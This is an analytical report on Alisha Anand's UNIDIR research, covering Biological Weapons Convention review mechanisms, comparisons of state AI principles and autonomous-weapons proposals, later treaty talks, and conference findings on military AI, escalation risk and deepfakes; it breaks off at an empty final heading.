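# Alisha Anand's work on military AI governance and confidence-building at UNIDIR

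## Who Alisha Anand is and what she has published

Alisha Anand is an international security researcher who wrote for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research institute within the UN, from 2020 to 2023. She wrote about how new technology affects arms control, and increasingly about artificial intelligence. In much of the AI work, she and her co-authors compared documents that governments had adopted or submitted and identified where they agree.

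She holds a BA in politics and international studies from the University of Warwick and a master's degree in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School at Tufts University, where she specialised in international security and international law. Before joining UNIDIR in Geneva, she worked on non-proliferation and export controls, which aim to stop dangerous weapons and their ingredients from spreading. She did this work at the Indian foreign ministry's division for disarmament and international security, at a think tank called the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, and at a business association, the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce & Industry.

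### Posts and publications

Anand wrote her earliest UNIDIR report, *Life Sciences, International Security and Disarmament* (2020), while she was a programme assistant in the Security and Technology Programme. It is the only UNIDIR report she wrote alone. It summarizes a two-day conference on gene editing, do-it-yourself biology, automated "cloud" laboratories and nanobiotechnology. The conference was the second Innovations Dialogue, a UNIDIR series on technology and international security that began in 2019.

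By 2021 Anand was a research assistant, and she co-wrote four texts that year. Two came out of a project on the Biological Weapons Convention. *Science and Technology Reviews under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Anand, Revill and colleagues, 2021) is a conference poster from July that outlines the project. Anand is the first of its four authors, though James Revill presented it. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) is the full study. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) matches the institute's earlier studies to the topics of the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. *Deepfakes, Trust & International Security* (Anand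 and Bianco, 2021), published in December, reports on the third Innovations Dialogue.

Her next paper, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies*, compared what states had proposed in the LAWS talks. It came out in August 2022 (Anand and Puscas, 2022), and an updated edition in May 2023 extended the comparison to the end of 2022 (Anand and Puscas, 2023). In February 2023 Anand, by then an associate researcher, published *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* with Harry Deng, a brief on the AI principles that states have adopted (Anand and Deng, 2023). *AI Disruption, Peace & Security*, published the same year, reported on the fourth Innovations Dialogue (Anand and He, 2023). No publication or post of hers after 2023 has been found.

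### Whose views these are

The UN General Assembly set up UNIDIR to do independent research on disarmament, arms control and international security, according to UNIDIR's annual report to the Assembly. UNIDIR relies on voluntary contributions. When Anand wrote her first report, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft funded its Security and Technology Programme. By 2023, Czechia and Italy had joined the list of funders and Norway had left it. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina (2026) thanks all six of those governments, France and Microsoft. The programme's regular funders are therefore European states and a company that sells AI, a much narrower group than the states whose documents the programme compares.

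UNIDIR attaches a standard notice to its reports saying that the views are the sole responsibility of the individual authors and are not necessarily those of the UN, the institute, its staff or its sponsors. The notice doesn't establish what Anand herself thinks, because she wrote nearly everything with other people and most of it describes what somebody else had said or adopted.

The conference reports need particular care because some sections draw on keynote speeches, and the forecasts in those sections are the speaker's even where there are no quotation marks. The 2020 report has a section called "A Revolution in Evolution" on the new ease of reading and writing DNA. A footnote credits it to a keynote by Andrew Hessel, president of the biotechnology company Humane Genomics, and one of the section's examples of promising work is a cancer treatment from his company. Anand and Bianco likewise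 drew their opening section on deepfakes from a keynote by the writer Nina Schick.

A reader can more safely credit Anand and her co-authors with deciding which documents to compare, how to sort them and what counts as agreement. Those decisions involve a good deal of judgement, but less opinion than the phrase "her views" suggests.

### The Biological Weapons Convention study

Revill led UNIDIR's programme on weapons of mass destruction, and Giacomo Persi Paoli led the programme Anand worked in. Their joint study is about biology and draws on interviews and a survey of governments. It uses more original evidence than the work on AI principles, which began as desk research.

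The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons. In 2020 Anand had asked whether the treaty could cope with synthetic agents unlike anything in nature. Revill and colleagues considered the treaty's scope sound, since it defines a biological weapon by intent, and looked at a more practical weakness. The member states have no director-general or scientific board to tell them what is changing. They have annual expert meetings, a Review Conference every five years, and an Implementation Support Unit that serves as a secretariat. Meanwhile, the number of countries publishing academic articles on biotechnology rose from 31 in 1990 to 113 in 2018. The expert meetings had also drawn complaints, including that states fixed the topics five years ahead and that too many non-specialists spoke.

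To work out what a proper review body should look like, the three authors examined 20 advisory bodies under other treaties and organisations, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies, and read the proposals that member states had made since 1980. They also sent an anonymous survey to all 183 member states and followed up by email and telephone. Forty-two states, fewer than one in four, replied. The authors say the results are illustrative, not statistically representative. States that care about the subject were presumably more likely to answer.

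Of the 42, 39 called a review mechanism "essential" or "important". Behind that near-unanimity the states wanted different things:

- All 41 states that answered the question wanted the body to look at risks from new science. On international cooperation, which Article X of the treaty covers, they split by region: 16 of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned Movement group thought it important or essential, against 7 of 16 from the Western Group.
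- On membership, 23 favoured a limited group of experts and 12 some form of open participation.
- Nearly all wanted the body to produce recommendations (37 of 38), although the authors found it unclear what states would do with them.

The study describes membership as the issue most likely to divide states. A small group is cheap and manageable but cannot cover all of biology. An open group brings in more expertise and more countries, but governments might send whomever they like and the discussion might become political. The study sets out both models and a hybrid, with a budget for each.

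| Model | How it would work | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 20–30 experts, nominated by states, meet for a week and again for three days to draft | $405,090, or $329,630 with the drafting done online |
| Open-ended | Any state may send one or two experts to a one-week meeting, mostly at its own expense | $319,030 |
| Hybrid | An open one-week meeting yields a technical report; a committee of 20 experts turns it into briefings and recommendations | $399,873 |

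None of the totals includes interpretation. The largest item in each is $188,580 for a new full-time post in the Implementation Support Unit. Without its second meeting, the limited model would cost only about $10,600 more than the open one, whose total excludes what most states would spend on sending their own experts. The hybrid estimate looks slightly too high because it includes funding for 25 people to attend a meeting of a 20-member committee. Cost is therefore a poor reason to prefer one model to another. If states shared the cost on the usual UN scale, many would pay less than $100 a year.

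Travel funding could still be a problem. The limited model, which is more popular, relies on states jointly covering its members' travel, but only 14 of 40 respondents were willing to do that for all participants.

Revill and colleagues did not recommend one option, though they plainly thought the hybrid worth considering. They urged states to agree first on why they want a review, whom it is for and how they would use the advice, and to start those consultations early, before the Ninth Review Conference, due in 2022. The German government was a partner in the project and had proposed its own 21-member expert forum, which makes it more reassuring that Revill and colleagues did not take a side.

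*Staring at disarmament's Rubik Cube*, a 2021 outside analysis of the survey on the disarmament website The Trench, is less hopeful about the politics. It points out that the questions linked scientific review to each other issue one at a time, so the answers cannot show what a state would trade for it. A reply of "not important" might come from a state ready to block the idea, or from one holding it back as a bargaining chip. Because members decide by consensus, that difference matters far more than the 39 favourable replies. The analysis guesses from Iran's conduct at the 2016 conference that Iran gave the single "not important" answer, and recalls that in 2011 Spain alone blocked a modest budget increase for the support unit. That precedent makes the "less than $100" figure less reassuring. The study partly concedes the point, judging a mechanism unlikely to win consensus except within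 a wider package that offers something to everyone.

### The vocabulary of the AI work

The AI reports have the same difficulty in the background, and a few terms of their own.

*Responsible AI* means governing AI systems, from research to use, through principles and tools for applying them. One principle might be that a human always remains accountable for what a system does. The tools include testing standards and risk assessments, and Anand and He say that adopting principles without such tools is not enough.

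A *confidence-building measure* (CBM) is a step governments take, such as sharing information or giving notice, to reduce mistrust and the risk of misreading one another. UNIDIR began a project on CBMs for AI in 2022 to help make the environment for developing and using the technology safer and more transparent. Anand and Deng hoped that mapping states' principles would itself increase transparency and trust, which is roughly the purpose of a CBM.

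The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS is the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, and it grew out of expert meetings that began in 2014. Its current task, which India quotes at the top of *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), is to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording leaves open whether the result would even be a treaty. Because any one government can hold up a text, it is useful to know exactly which points nobody disputes, which is probably the best case for the patient comparison that Anand and her colleagues did. The GGE is no longer the only venue, since discussions on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, as Bruun, Palayer and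 Boulanin record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026).

*AI in the military domain* covers more than lethal autonomous weapons. Armed forces also use AI to sift surveillance data, defend networks, run training simulations and plan supplies, which need not involve a weapon. UNIDIR lists a 2023 report by its staff on 18 military tasks outside the selection and attack of targets. It also lists a 2020 report on a grey zone between AI-enabled weapons and civilian software in military hands, where AI feeds into military decisions. Software that advises a commander may affect who lives and dies without counting as an autonomous weapon, and a rule written only for lethal autonomous weapons would not cover it. UNIDIR (2025) describes its work as covering AI both within and beyond weapon systems. This difference in scope also affects which documents a researcher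 can fairly compare. Anand and Deng note that the GGE's guiding principles deal only with autonomy in weapon systems, while NATO's principles extend to a range of other military uses.

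## Comparing what states have written on military AI

Anand and Deng dealt with this difference in scope by making their list of principles general enough for any sector. They had little choice, because so few governments had published principles for military AI by early 2023 that a list built from defence documents alone would have contained too little to be useful. Using general principles made the comparison possible but also caused most of its problems.

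### How the principles brief works

Anand and Deng started from 11 sets of AI principles that intergovernmental bodies had adopted, because they considered these the clearest expression of what states already shared. The sets include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the World Health Organization's principles for health care, a Council of Europe charter on AI in the courts and two modules of a digital trade agreement. Only NATO's principles and those of the GGE concern defence. From the 11 sets, Anand and Deng drafted a list of 18 principles, each with a one-line definition.

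They then searched for principles in 193 states and found them in 26. They revised their list to reflect the national documents, adding four principles that states stressed more: international cooperation, a risk-based approach, human autonomy, and a rule against building AI to harm or deceive people. They also folded proportionality into compliance with law, and split two broad principles, reliability and sustainability, into seven narrower ones. By coincidence, the resulting common taxonomy also has 26 entries. The definitions are short because they cover only the "lowest common denominator" of what the adopters meant.

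For example, the draft defined reliability as testing a system to make sure it does what it should in the conditions where people will use it. Anand and Deng found three different ideas under that heading in the national documents, so they made three entries. *Resilience* kept the original meaning. *Data quality* covers training a system on sound data. *Redundancy* means that users do not rely too heavily on AI and can carry on if it fails. Anand and Deng then checked each state's document for each idea, and counted it even if it appeared only in the explanation of another principle. They found resilience in 12 states' documents, data quality in 9 and redundancy in 2.

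The scores therefore depend partly on how finely the authors divided topics into entries. If they had kept reliability as one entry, it would have scored at least 12, and the neglect of backup plans would not have shown. By contrast, they combined three terms in the entry "human oversight, judgement or control", which scores 19, although governments argue over those terms in the GGE.

| Principle | Meaning, in brief | States (of 26) |
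|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | AI should not create or reinforce unintended bias | 25 |
| Explainability | The people concerned can understand a result or how the system reached it | 21 |
| Inclusiveness | Everyone can share in the benefits of AI | 21 |
| Safety | Developers and users prevent unintended harm | 20 |
| Human oversight, judgement or control | People choose what to delegate and can step in | 19 |
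| Security | Developers and users prevent or fix weaknesses open to attack | 19 |
| Compliance with law | AI follows national and international law | 18 |
| International cooperation | States cooperate to avoid a malicious arms race and promote safety rules | 5 |
| Redundancy | Users can carry on if the AI fails | 2 |

### What the counts measure

The 26 states are spread unevenly across the UN's regional groups. Twelve belong to the Western European and Others Group, which has 28 members in the brief's count, and 11 to the Asia-Pacific Group, which has 55. Two are Latin American and one, Ukraine, is Eastern European. Anand and Deng searched for principles from 54 African states and found none. In their preliminary comparison of the Western and Asia-Pacific groups, impartiality, inclusiveness and safety were among the top five principles for both. The Asia-Pacific states put more weight on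 social benefit and a risk-based approach, and the Western states on explainability and law.

Only the United States and the United Kingdom had written their principles for armed forces, which is a more serious problem for a brief on defence. For other states, Anand and Deng used national principles unless the text ruled out defence, so they included principles that did not mention it. They left out Russia because its code of ethics expressly excludes military use.

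Under this rule, the counts mostly measure civilian AI policy. The sample includes Australia and Canada for their civilian principles, but leaves out their defence ethics frameworks, which the paper lists, because a framework can't be compared one to one with a set of principles. France is missing because it had defence documents but no set of principles. Finland is included for a report on work, skills and ethics in the age of AI.

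Some of the documents are also a poor fit for a study of what states have officially adopted. The source for the United Arab Emirates is a set of guidelines from Smart Dubai, a programme of one emirate. Israel's is a text on a university website, and one of China's three is a draft industry pledge still open for comment. The brief also omits four "preliminary" principles that Singapore's defence ministry established in 2021, which Liivoja (2025) lists in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*. Anand and Deng counted Singapore by its civilian framework, so they found two states with defence principles when they should have counted three.

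The figures also contain small errors. Security scores 19 in the annex, the same as human oversight, but is missing from the chart of the most common principles. The 25 for impartiality is probably one too high. The regional charts show 11 Western and 10 Asia-Pacific states, so even if all three remaining states mentioned it, the total would be 24. The charts of explicit and implicit mentions, with 22 and 2, also add up to 24. These errors don't change the ranking much, but readers can't trace them because Anand and Deng published totals without the marks for each state.

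The authors anticipated much of this criticism. They called the findings preliminary and the taxonomy a non-authoritative tool. They warned that desk research could miss documents, for example because of translation, and planned to refine the data with UNIDIR's AI Policy Portal. They also said that some principles might apply differently to defence, or not at all. They defended using civilian texts on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology and armed forces buy much of it from civilian companies.

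Liivoja's work gives that argument some support. "Human-centricity", one of the British defence principles, comes from general debates about AI governance, and Liivoja's example is a Japanese civilian document that Anand and Deng also used. Liivoja compares seven texts relevant to military AI, including the American, British, Singaporean and NATO principles, and several of the principles that scored high in the brief also appear there. The American, British and NATO principles all include addressing bias and making what a system does understandable or traceable. Inclusiveness (21 states in the brief) and social benefit (18) have no obvious counterpart in Liivoja's comparison. These look like civilian concerns that the method carried over into a defence study.

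Liivoja also explains that a state may leave out a principle without disagreeing with it. The American, British and Singaporean sets do not list lawfulness separately, although all three governments accept that they must obey the law. The score of 18 therefore does not show that eight states have doubts about legal compliance.

Anand and Deng announced a second phase, which would use interviews and workshops to study how armed forces put principles into practice and how governments hold civilian suppliers to them. It is unclear whether UNIDIR ever published the results as a second phase, but it did return to the questions. Afina describes a 2025 exercise in which participants ranked the assurances they would want before buying AI for electronic warfare, surveillance swarms and decision support.

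It is also unclear how many states have a defence AI policy today. The brief's figure is old, and at UNIDIR's 2025 consultations, states in every region reported progress since 2024, including new or revised national AI strategies and defence frameworks. According to Liivoja, about 60 states had endorsed the US-sponsored Political Declaration on military AI by late 2024, but a state can endorse the declaration without having its own policy.

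### Six proposals on autonomous weapons

The other comparison, Anand and Puscas's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), had better material because it covered six proposals that governments had put to the same body on the same subject. Anand and Puscas sorted the wording of each proposal under ten themes they had chosen and looked for common language and differences. They prepared the paper for a May 2022 roundtable sponsored by New Zealand and Switzerland. Both countries had signed one of the six proposals, but Anand and Puscas do not judge any of the six.

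| Proposal | Submitted by | Outcome sought | Term for human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | Brazil, Chile, Mexico (June 2021) | A framework leading to a binding treaty | "sufficient control", "meaningful human control" |
| Outline | France, Germany (September 2021) | A framework that states carry out nationally | "appropriate/sufficient human control" |
| Principles and Good Practices | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, UK, US (March 2022) | Non-binding principles | "control", "human command and control" |
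| Roadmap | Ten sponsors, including Argentina and the Philippines (March 2022) | Talks on a binding protocol | "meaningful human control" |
| IHL Document | UK (March 2022) | A non-binding manual on the law | "human control" |
| Working Paper | 23 sponsors, including Austria and Switzerland (April 2022) | Prohibitions and agreed limits | "human control" |

The first edition of the paper dates the French and German outline to September 2022, which is after the paper was published. The 2023 edition corrects the date to September 2021. Even the first edition notes that two of the proposals were submitted under an earlier mandate, which ended in December 2021.

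All six proposals state or imply that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons. This law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. All six also recognize the value of national legal reviews of new weapons. Five say that people must stay responsible for decisions to use force, and five say that states must not develop or use weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

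The states did agree here, but mostly to obey law that already bound them. They disagreed over whether to add to that law. The Elements and the Roadmap call for a binding instrument, while the American-backed group offered principles that each state would apply as it saw fit. The two camps often had the same measures in mind. For example, limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of an attack appear in the Working Paper as rules for states to agree on, and in the Principles and Good Practices as possible ways to reduce risk.

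It is harder to tell where the states disagree about human control. A commander might, for example, send a drone into a defined area for an hour to destroy tanks and let the drone pick the tank. The French and German outline would ban weapons that operate outside a human chain of command. This drone is inside one, so the ban would presumably not apply to it. The Roadmap and the Working Paper describe a weapon as unlawful if it selects and engages targets without any human control. The adjectives in the table don't show whether setting the area and the hour counts as control or whether a person has to approve the particular tank, so it is unclear whether these two papers would treat the drone as unlawful.

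Anand and Puscas ended their paper with questions for the GGE's July session, at least one for each theme. They asked what would make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances, what human control the law requires as machine learning advances, and how lawyers should review weapons with varying degrees of autonomy. The British proposal had included blunter questions, such as what failure rate is acceptable in testing and whether a system that keeps learning needs a new legal review. Anand and Puscas's questions were probably the most useful part of their paper for a negotiator, because a government can agree that humanitarian law applies without having an answer to any of them.

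The 2022 comparison included no proposal from Russia or China, which was a big gap because common ground among the other states is of limited use in a body that decides by consensus.

### The 2023 edition

The update, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), compares ten proposals, now including one each from Russia and China. It adds the possible benefits of autonomy as an eleventh theme and drops the closing questions. Anand had left her UNIDIR post by the time it came out.

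Their main new finding was that a "two-tier approach" was gaining widespread support. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. But on the terms China and Russia proposed, a state could accept both tiers and give up very little. China would prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, and lists five basic characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to count as unacceptable, one with an off switch would not be prohibited. Russia offered a definition that leaves out drones and existing highly automated systems.

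The update overstates the agreement in one place. It says all ten proposals agree that states must not develop weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but notes two pages later that Russia's paper refers only to prohibitions on use. The section on accountability still refers to "five proposals" with views on the subject, a figure from the first edition, but then describes the views of several more. The totals are worth checking against the individual proposals before relying on them.

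### The talks since 2022

In November 2022 the Convention's members told the GGE to "intensify" its work but left its mandate otherwise largely unchanged. By May 2023 a draft treaty, Protocol VI, had 14 sponsors, up from eight. By November 2024 the GGE had its own draft, a "rolling text" that it revised as talks went on. According to Liivoja, states were by then considering whether an eventual instrument should refer to some of the existing AI principles, which would link the two kinds of document that Anand had compared separately.

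On 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two governments might block an agreement at the GGE's last session before the 2026 review conference. The next day, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress on definition, one of the ten themes in 2022, although critics considered the report heavily watered down.

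The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the result. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, published a count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, also puts support at around 100 countries, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The conference ended with a pledge to develop new rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding.

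Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the final days of the conference. Løvold's tone shows a preference for a treaty, but the account of the outcome is consistent with Farge's. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, a new sentence limited the protocol mainly to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". On the last night, the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Both were removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

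The three-word phrase that Russia wanted removed nearly summarizes the two-tier approach, and it resembles the Convention's full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". "Elaborate", the verb that replaced "negotiate", had been in the GGE's mandate since December 2021, when states told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". After five years of talks, states had moved from possible measures to an instrument, but they had not decided its legal force.

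Positions on that point have hardly shifted since Anand and Puscas first set them out. The United States was promoting non-binding principles in 2022 and opposed binding rules in 2026. Any of the Convention's 128 parties can still block a text. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the current UN framework, and Løvold thinks states now have no other route. A treaty made elsewhere would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and Israel probably wouldn't join, and its supporters would most want it to cover those countries' weapons.

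## What the expert conferences of 2021 and 2022 reported

Besides comparing official documents, Anand co-wrote reports on two UNIDIR conferences, using what invited experts said there as evidence. The 2021 Innovations Dialogue, on deepfakes, had 20 speakers and nearly 1,000 participants. The 2022 Dialogue covered AI and security more broadly, with 26 speakers and nearly 1,700 participants in New York and online.

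The conference reports summarize the speakers' claims without testing them, and often name the speaker only in a footnote. In the 2021 report, for example, "experts suggest" that 90 to 95 per cent of online video will be synthetic by 2030, but the footnote lists one expert, Nina Schick.

Anand and He contributed only by selecting and arranging what the speakers said. Readers can rarely tell what they left out, but the agenda on UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2022* (2022) page lists four subjects for a panel on domains of warfare: cyberspace, biotechnology, nuclear risk and outer space. Anand and He have sections on the first three but none on space, perhaps because the speakers didn't discuss it. Anand also moderated the panel on military operations, so she had some influence over a discussion that she later summarized.

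### Military uses of AI, then and now

Anand's panel set out to look beyond autonomous weapons, at command, surveillance, planning and logistics. Margarita Konaev of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, described AI as something that improves other military systems, not a weapon in itself. She listed four things that armed forces wanted from it:

- Speed: commanders observe, orient themselves, decide and act more quickly. Strategists call this cycle the OODA loop.
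- Coordination: forces in different places communicate better and manage their supplies better.
- Survivability: uncrewed systems keep working where people can't, which puts fewer people at risk.
- Precision: image recognition finds targets in large amounts of video.

Konaev thought military uses of AI at the time were "rudimentary and not at scale". The most prominent was sifting intelligence data. She said AI's value in combat was unproven and in many ways untested.

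The part about scale is out of date, at least for the United States. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines streams of data and speeds up targeting, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Stanley was promoting the system, and his figure doesn't show how many of those strikes depended on AI.

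The word "untested" was doubtful even in 2022. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by Katrina Manson, recounts that the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, so nobody could have expected Konaev to discuss it. A public conference can cover only what its speakers know and may disclose, which is a serious limit when the subject is military technology.

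"Unproven" has turned out to be the more accurate description. Shabibi analysed the early use of Maven in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the AI had reduced it. Because the military keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, the increase can't be attributed to the software. The Syrian case may be more instructive. The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the survivor's account is true, people drew the wrong conclusion about the men inside, and better detection alone would not have saved them.

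Anand and He also warned that AI was "brittle" because it made mistakes in unfamiliar conditions and an enemy could fool or hack it. They said it might therefore be less precise than human operators in a complex battle. This argument depends on the state of the technology and has become outdated faster than the others. The conference took place a month before ChatGPT was released, and the report describes AI as good at narrow, well-defined tasks.

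An example from the opening panel, in a passage drawn largely from the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, has aged much better. A system that sorts people into civilians and combatants can mistake a civilian for a combatant or miss a combatant. An imperfect system may not be able to avoid both errors at once, so somebody has to decide which matters more, even if the system improves and makes fewer errors.

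### Faster decisions and escalation

Anand and He write that faster military decisions could lead to miscalculation and inadvertent escalation. They give no source for this general claim, but they credit the nuclear version to Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li was concerned that swift action and reaction could cause miscalculations and lead to the inadvertent use of nuclear weapons.

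The report doesn't set out the steps, but presumably one state first uses AI to shorten the time between a warning and a response. Its rival would then expect to be hit sooner and shorten its own response time. Both would have less time to find out whether a warning comes from an attack, an exercise or a software error. Each could also mistake the other's precautions for preparation for a strike, so the situation could escalate even if neither government wanted a war.

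AI could also give leaders more time. If software finishes an analysis in minutes that used to take hours, they can spend the hours thinking. Anand and He partly allow for this when they say that AI could help commanders judge threats more accurately as well as more quickly. The effect on escalation therefore depends a lot on what armed forces do with the time they save. The pace of the Iran campaign suggests that they use at least some of it to strike more targets. This is weak evidence about escalation, though, because the war had already begun, and the argument is mainly about crises in which leaders could still hold back. Anand and He cite no case in which AI caused an escalation.

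They describe another nuclear danger, which can arise without any error and gets worse as AI becomes more accurate. AI could help a state find its enemy's nuclear forces. That state might feel safer because it could destroy them in a first strike, but the enemy would have reason to fear losing its weapons and might be tempted to use them early.

Progress in AI has therefore made the 2022 warnings about brittleness less pressing, and those about speed and the ability to find hidden weapons more so. Anand and He report "general agreement among nuclear experts" that people should make the critical decisions, because AI was unpredictable, brittle and hard to understand, though the section reporting this draws on just two speakers, Li and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley. If unreliable software were the only reason to keep people in charge, the case would weaken as the software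 improved. The danger of acting too fast is a better reason, because it applies to reliable systems too.

### Three cautions for national strategies

By 2022 many governments were writing AI strategies, some specifically for defence. UNIDIR later drafted guidelines for such strategies. Kerstin Vignard, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and a UNIDIR fellow, cautioned these governments on three points.

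Her first point was that AI involves trade-offs. Developers who train an algorithm for one objective are not training it for another, and principles can also conflict. For example, a system that adapts during a battle may perform better but be harder to predict. The people who build and buy such systems need guidance on what to prioritize, including when money and time are short.

Vignard also said that innovation is uncertain. AI had surprised people with its performance, but its outputs were not always benign or useful. She therefore advised governments to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to provide redress when something goes wrong.

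The last caution, and in her view the most important, was that "not every nail needs an AI-enabled hammer". Before buying anything, a defence ministry should work out which problems suit AI and which solutions are worth pursuing given the current state of the technology.

The first two cautions are hard to disagree with and would apply to most new technologies. The third is more demanding because it means some projects don't go ahead. More tasks would pass the test now than in 2022, but officials still have to apply it, and enthusiasm for AI makes that difficult. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, said "everybody wants this" as the Pentagon extended Maven to all its commands. Mazol also named secure computing power as one of the department's biggest challenges. A military short of computing power has to choose which problems to use AI for, with or without guidance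 from its strategy.

Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency expected procurement to slow adoption. He said armed forces typically take 10 to 15 years to acquire and fully deploy a technology, and that even a very fast process would take at least two, because they must meet safety standards, train people and write manuals. Maven's history partly confirms this. The formal process was about as slow as he said, since the deputy defence secretary ordered Maven's transition to a formal programme only in March 2026, but US forces were already using it in the field by the end of 2017.

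### From principles to practice

Anand and He say that a government or company that has set AI principles should then give detailed guidance to the people who develop and use AI. It also needs tools and offices to apply the guidance, accurate documentation for every system, and standards for testing and certifying each one. Training and senior leaders' support should make these practices part of normal work.

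The report's main military example is the Pentagon, which adopted ethical principles in 2020 and then published a plan for applying them. The report dates the plan to 2021, although the document it cites is from 2022. The plan has more than 60 lines of effort under six headings, including testing, procurement and staff training, and names the organisation responsible for each line of effort.

The other examples come mostly from companies. Microsoft engineers must report any planned system that could threaten human rights, affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, or cause injury. A specialist team then works with them on it. Sony made an ethics assessment a compulsory part of quality control for its electronics.

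These are sensible procedures, but the accounts come largely from the companies' own staff and publications, and Microsoft also helps fund the UNIDIR programme that organised the conference. Anand and He don't mention any system that a review stopped or changed. They say that Responsible AI builds trust, which enables rapid adoption. That may be true, but rapid adoption is not a benefit to anyone who worries that armed forces are already moving too fast.

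S. Kate Devitt, chief scientist at an Australian defence research centre, added that civilian and military rules need to align, so that companies working for armed forces follow national principles for military AI. Aligned rules help when both sides want the work to go ahead. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after protests over its involvement in AI targeting, and Palantir took its place. The protesters objected to the work itself, so better-aligned rules would not have satisfied them.

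Anand spoke to diplomats the same autumn at a side event of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) hosted it with UNIDIR. According to UNODA (2022), she presented findings from UNIDIR's mapping and comparison of national AI principles, the project behind her February 2023 brief with Deng. UNODA doesn't say what the findings were, but it reports a lively discussion afterwards about the diversion and misuse of AI tools.

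### Deepfakes and trust between states

A deepfake is video, audio, an image or text created or altered with AI, usually to deceive. Anand and Bianco considered what could happen if one reached a government during a crisis. In an example they credit to Petr Topychkanov, a deepfake makes it appear that a nuclear-armed state has put its arsenal on high alert, and other nuclear states raise their own alert levels in response. The state shown in the deepfake would then have a real reason to raise its alert level too.

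Fake satellite images could mislead military planners in the same way, or support a false accusation that a state had broken an arms control treaty. Anand and Bianco said that deepfakes alone might not lead to nuclear use and that there were few public examples of large-scale harm. A government with enough time can check a suspicious video against its own intelligence, so deepfakes and faster decisions are more dangerous together than separately.

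The opposite problem is the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty party can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. A state caught breaking a treaty could claim that authentic satellite images were fake.

Recent evidence suggests that liars have plenty of doubt to exploit. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos and were right 60% of the time. They recognized only 43% of the clips generated from text and mistook 36% of the real footage for AI. The study reports a general bias toward assuming that videos are synthetic, but its averages don't show one, since participants called slightly fewer than half of all clips synthetic. People may also be more suspicious in a test than at home, but a liar only needs some of the audience to be unsure.

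It is too early to say whether Schick's forecast of 90 to 95% was right. In Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, with data from May 2026, low-quality AI videos made up 59% of the first 500 shown to a new TikTok account, compared with 21% for a new YouTube account and 1.3% in TikTok's fashion category. Kapwing, a video-editing company, counted only obvious, low-quality AI content, so it probably missed the best fakes, and a new user's feed is not a sample of all online video. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates the output of specialised text-to-video services at 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos in 2026, but calculating a percentage would also require a total for all online video. The security argument doesn't depend on the forecast, because one convincing fake at the wrong moment could do the damage.

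### Remedies for deepfakes

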